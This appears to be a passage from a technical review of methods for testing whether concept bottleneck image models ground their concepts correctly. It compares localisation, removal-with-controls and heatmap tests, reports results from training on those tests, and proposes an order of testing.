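On the cars, the label-free CBM pointed to the right part almost twice as often as VLG-CBM, but its score fell only half as much when the part was deleted. It may have drawn more evidence from the rest of the car, or VLG-CBM may have been more sensitive to black boxes anywhere in the image. The two models may also have been tested on different concepts, since the label-free CBM's training filtered out some that the other models kept. VLG-CBM still kept 91% of its score after deletion, so it is hardly well grounded.

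The reversal on skin disease is less convincing. The label-free CBM leads by only two points in inclusion, on 100 annotated photographs, and the locality-aware model leads in overlap and coverage. The gap in the deletion test is also relatively smaller in raw scores. The published ratios and differences imply that the average score fell from about 0.85 to 0.69 for the label-free CBM and from about 0.80 to 0.52 for the locality-aware model. On this 0-to-1 scale, the locality-aware model's drop is two-thirds larger. Converted back to raw scores, the drops are roughly 1.0 and 1.3, so the locality-aware model's is about a third larger.

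Results on CUB also conflict when the tester replaces an attribute instead of blacking it out. Of the six models that Alshami and colleagues compared, the standard CBM most often correctly marked the old attribute as absent in SUB's generated birds, but it had the second-lowest EPG with Grad-CAM. The two scores have a rank correlation of −0.54, which could easily be chance with so few models. The standard CBM also marked the new attribute as present least often, so it may simply be less likely to mark these attributes as present, whether or not they are in the image.

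*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* provides stronger evidence of disagreement because its removal test has controls. CEM had a higher CTS than ProtoCBM on all six collections, by about 20 points or more on five of them, but ProtoCBM had the higher drop rate on five. On celebrity faces, CEM's CTS was 24 points higher, but its drop rate was 53.8%, compared with 70.5% for ProtoCBM.

CEM's result on faces is close to a hit without a flip, though hits are easy to score on that dataset. General damage from the patch probably doesn't explain ProtoCBM's higher drop rate, since the controls caused similar damage. Its heatmaps may be misleading instead. They were computed from the output of the network's final block, whereas CEM's were computed from the input to that block, so the two models' CTS results are not fully comparable.

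### The numbers on a speed limit sign

Removal conflicted with the accuracy split on the traffic signs that Heidemann and colleagues examined. The split made "number 2" look like the worse-learned concept, but only erasing the 2 had much effect on either prediction. The researchers suspected a feature that comparing two concepts can't capture.

The signs give a clue to what such a feature could be. In GTSRB, the 120 km/h sign has both a 1 and a 2, the 100 km/h sign has a 1 but no 2, and the 20 km/h sign has a 2 but no 1. The two tests therefore used different signs, since the independent samples are the 100 and 20 km/h signs, while either digit can be erased only from a 120 km/h sign.

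Suppose the network recognises a 120 km/h sign by the 2 in the middle and then predicts both digits. Erasing the 2 would change both predictions, and erasing the 1 would change neither. On a 20 km/h sign, the 2 is larger and on the left, so the network might miss it, which would lower the accuracy of "number 2" on the independent samples. This is a conjecture, and the rarity of 20 km/h signs in the training data could by itself lower the accuracy. Erasing the 2 from 20 km/h signs and the 1 from 100 km/h signs would help distinguish between these explanations.

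### Training for location and training for removal

Developers can also train a model on the tests. EA-CBM's training has three objectives that use region annotations. The first two, matching and grounding, train the model to put its evidence in the right place. Matching makes the weights for "black bill", for example, fit the features at the bill better than the weights for other concepts do. Grounding rewards positive evidence inside the concept region and penalises it outside.

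The third objective trains it to respond to removal. Let t be the change in the concept's raw score after an edit to the concept region, and c the change after an edit to a control region. For one photograph and one control, the training minimises

loss = ρ(c − t) + ½ρ(−t) + ½ψ(c), with ρ(u) = ln(1 + e^(0.25 − u))

The first term is small if removing the concept lowers the score much more than removing the control does. The second is small if removing the concept lowers the original score. The function ψ grows as c moves away from zero, so the model can't get a low loss just by raising its score when the control region is removed. If removing the bill lowers the score by 2 and removing the control lowers it by 0.1, the loss is about 0.26. If each removal lowers the score by 0.1, the loss is about 1.2.

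*What Truly Grounds a Concept?* reports results for every combination of the objectives, using the same photographs, masks and controls for each version, so we can see whether training for one test also improves the other. The table gives CTS and the drop rate, in per cent.

| Objectives | CUB: CTS | CUB: drop rate | Pascal-Part: CTS | Pascal-Part: drop rate | PACO-LVIS: CTS | PACO-LVIS: drop rate |
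|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 17.8 | 66.3 | 35.6 | 78.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 |
| Matching and grounding | 98.2 | 66.6 | 89.4 | 79.7 | 82.9 | 61.3 |
| Removal only | 23.5 | 95.2 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 44.4 | 77.2 |
| All three | 98.4 | 96.1 | 89.7 | 94.2 | 83.6 | 78.2 |

Training for one test barely improved the other on these collections. On CUB, the two location objectives raised CTS by 80 points but the drop rate by only 0.3 points. The removal objective alone raised the drop rate by 29 points and CTS by less than 6. On celebrity faces, a partial exception, the location objectives alone raised the drop rate from 76.1% to 90.8%.

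The size of the drop shows the same thing. On CUB, adding the removal objective to the other two made the average drop 9.5 times as large, while CTS rose by only 0.2 points. On FunnyBirds, adding it made the drop only 1.3 times as large, perhaps because that dataset's training images already included birds with missing parts.

These results probably occur because each cell can draw on the whole photograph. Location training can put the evidence for "blue crown" in the cells over the crown, even if those cells get their information from other parts of the photograph. Removal training can make the score depend on the crown's pixels through cells elsewhere. A faulty heatmap method can't explain the results, because EA-CBM's heatmaps are exact.

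The tests agreed better for the patch-based model from Saralajew and colleagues, in which each cell uses information only from its own patch. With species-level labels, the model's evidence was mostly on the head, and blurring the head changed the species prediction in 49.4% of cases, compared with 13.9% for other parts.

### What a score shows after training for it

After such training, a good score still shows that the behaviour carries over to new photographs. But it is weaker evidence that the model produces the behaviour in the intended way, because training rewards anything that improves the score.

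Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues showed this with text classifiers in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023). Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. The researchers added a component that recognises when a tester has removed words from a text and then changes the classifier's confidence to score well on the test. The removal scores rose sharply, but the predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stayed essentially the same.

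A concept model could similarly learn to report "absent" whenever a patch covered the bill. Its concept removal accuracy would then be 100%, even if it inferred bill colour from the head in every ordinary photograph. Patching a control region would expose a model that reacts to patches anywhere, but not one that reacts only to patches on the bill.

EA-CBM's removal objective doesn't rule out this shortcut. The test uses a different fill from the one used in training, but both are smooth patches with soft edges, so a model that had learned to respond to such patches might still pass. A stronger test would use a kind of removal that leaves no patch and played no part in training. For example, the software behind FunnyBirds could draw the same bird without its beak.

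Some evidence suggests that models trained with the removal objective learn more than patch detection. On unedited photographs of historic buildings from MonuMAI, all four versions with this objective had a higher mean average precision for concepts (80.5% to 82.7%) than the four without it (76.2% to 79.6%). However, MonuMAI is small, each version was trained only once, and the other collections showed much smaller differences or none.

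Few masks are needed to train a model to point to the right location. Training with masks for 200 of the CUB training photographs (5%) raised EA-CBM's CTS from 17.8% to 81.7%, while its concept precision fell slightly, from 32.8% to 31.9%. A high pointing score from a model trained on masks is therefore not evidence that it has become better at recognising the concepts.

Better-located heatmaps also don't always come with better performance on new kinds of images. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks with masks of the relevant area. On synthetic images, the network had to tell one cross from two, but the position of a small box also indicated the answer. The test images reversed the box's position. Networks with more of their evidence on the crosses did better on these images. On medical images,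 the mask-based methods also helped when the test data differed from the training data, but the improvement did not correspond closely to better heatmaps.

One of the synthetic results is also a reason to be cautious about interpreting misses. The researchers trained a network on images with all the pixels outside the masks shuffled, so it could not learn the box. The network classified the test images well, but its heatmaps still highlighted the box.

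Piland and Sweet (2025), in *Divisive Decisions*, are more positive about training with heatmaps. For two-class tasks, they used the heatmaps for both the right and the wrong class, along with regions that people had marked as important. In tasks such as detecting synthetic faces and abnormal chest X-rays, this improved performance on new data compared with using only the heatmap for the right class. Neither study tested concept models, but in both, the evidence for the training comes from predictions on new data, not from the heatmaps that the training had shaped.

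The locality-aware model shows how useful a held-out test can be. Its training shaped a map that is essentially Grad-CAM with the negative values left in, and Jeon and colleagues then measured location with Grad-CAM. The location scores therefore favour this model, although they are not circular, because the training target came from CLIP and not from the human boxes. Deletion was not part of the training, so it served as the held-out test. The model had the largest drop on all four collections, but the test had no control region.

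Choosing a model's settings can also make a test less independent. Jeon and colleagues chose their settings mainly for accuracy on validation images, but also considered how effective and reliable the explanations were.

### An order of testing

Heidemann and colleagues recommend using the tests together because each has its own limits. The order matters too, since researchers can use the result of one test to help decide what to try next.

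1. **Measure concept accuracy on labels for individual photographs, including the share of present concepts that the model finds.** This rules out a detector that is simply bad or nearly always answers "absent". It also supplies the true positives for the later tests.
2. **Compare dependent and independent samples, if there are enough of both.** A large gap suggests which listed concept may be a proxy, with no need for editing. A small gap doesn't clear the model, as "number 1" showed.
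3. **Remove the concept and, in separate copies, a matched control region.** If the report stays after a thorough removal, the model didn't need the concept in that photograph. If it disappears only when the concept is missing, general damage to the image is an unlikely cause.
4. **Make a heatmap and compare it with the heatmap for another concept.** If the report stayed, the peak suggests where the other evidence may be. If the report disappeared but the peak is elsewhere, the mask may have hidden a neighbouring part, or the model may need a second part.
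5. **Remove the suspected second part alone, and then both parts together.** This separates a proxy from redundant evidence, which a single removal can't do.
6. **Keep the part but change the property, for example by making the black bill orange.** This rules out a model that looks in the right place but responds to the wrong property.

The removal test comes before the heatmap check because if the model still reports a concept after it has been thoroughly removed, that result is informative even if the heatmap is wrong. If editing takes a lot of work, a tester can check the heatmaps first and use them to choose which concepts to edit.

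The fifth step needs three edited copies of each photograph. Suppose the second part is the head, and the tester can hide the rest of the head while leaving the bill visible. If the edits do no other damage, the model's reports of a black bill should be:

| What the model uses | Without the bill | Without the rest of the head | Without either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the bill | Absent | Present | Absent |
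| Only the head | Present | Absent | Absent |
| Either one is enough | Present | Present | Absent |
| Both are necessary | Absent | Absent | Absent |

If the model still reports a black bill without either part, it has enough evidence somewhere else, such as the wings or the background.

If a model was trained on one of these tests, the tester should use a different version of that test. If training hid image regions behind smooth patches, the test can use redrawn images or replaced attributes. If training shaped a Grad-CAM map, a heatmap method that doesn't use gradients or a removal test with controls is a better check.
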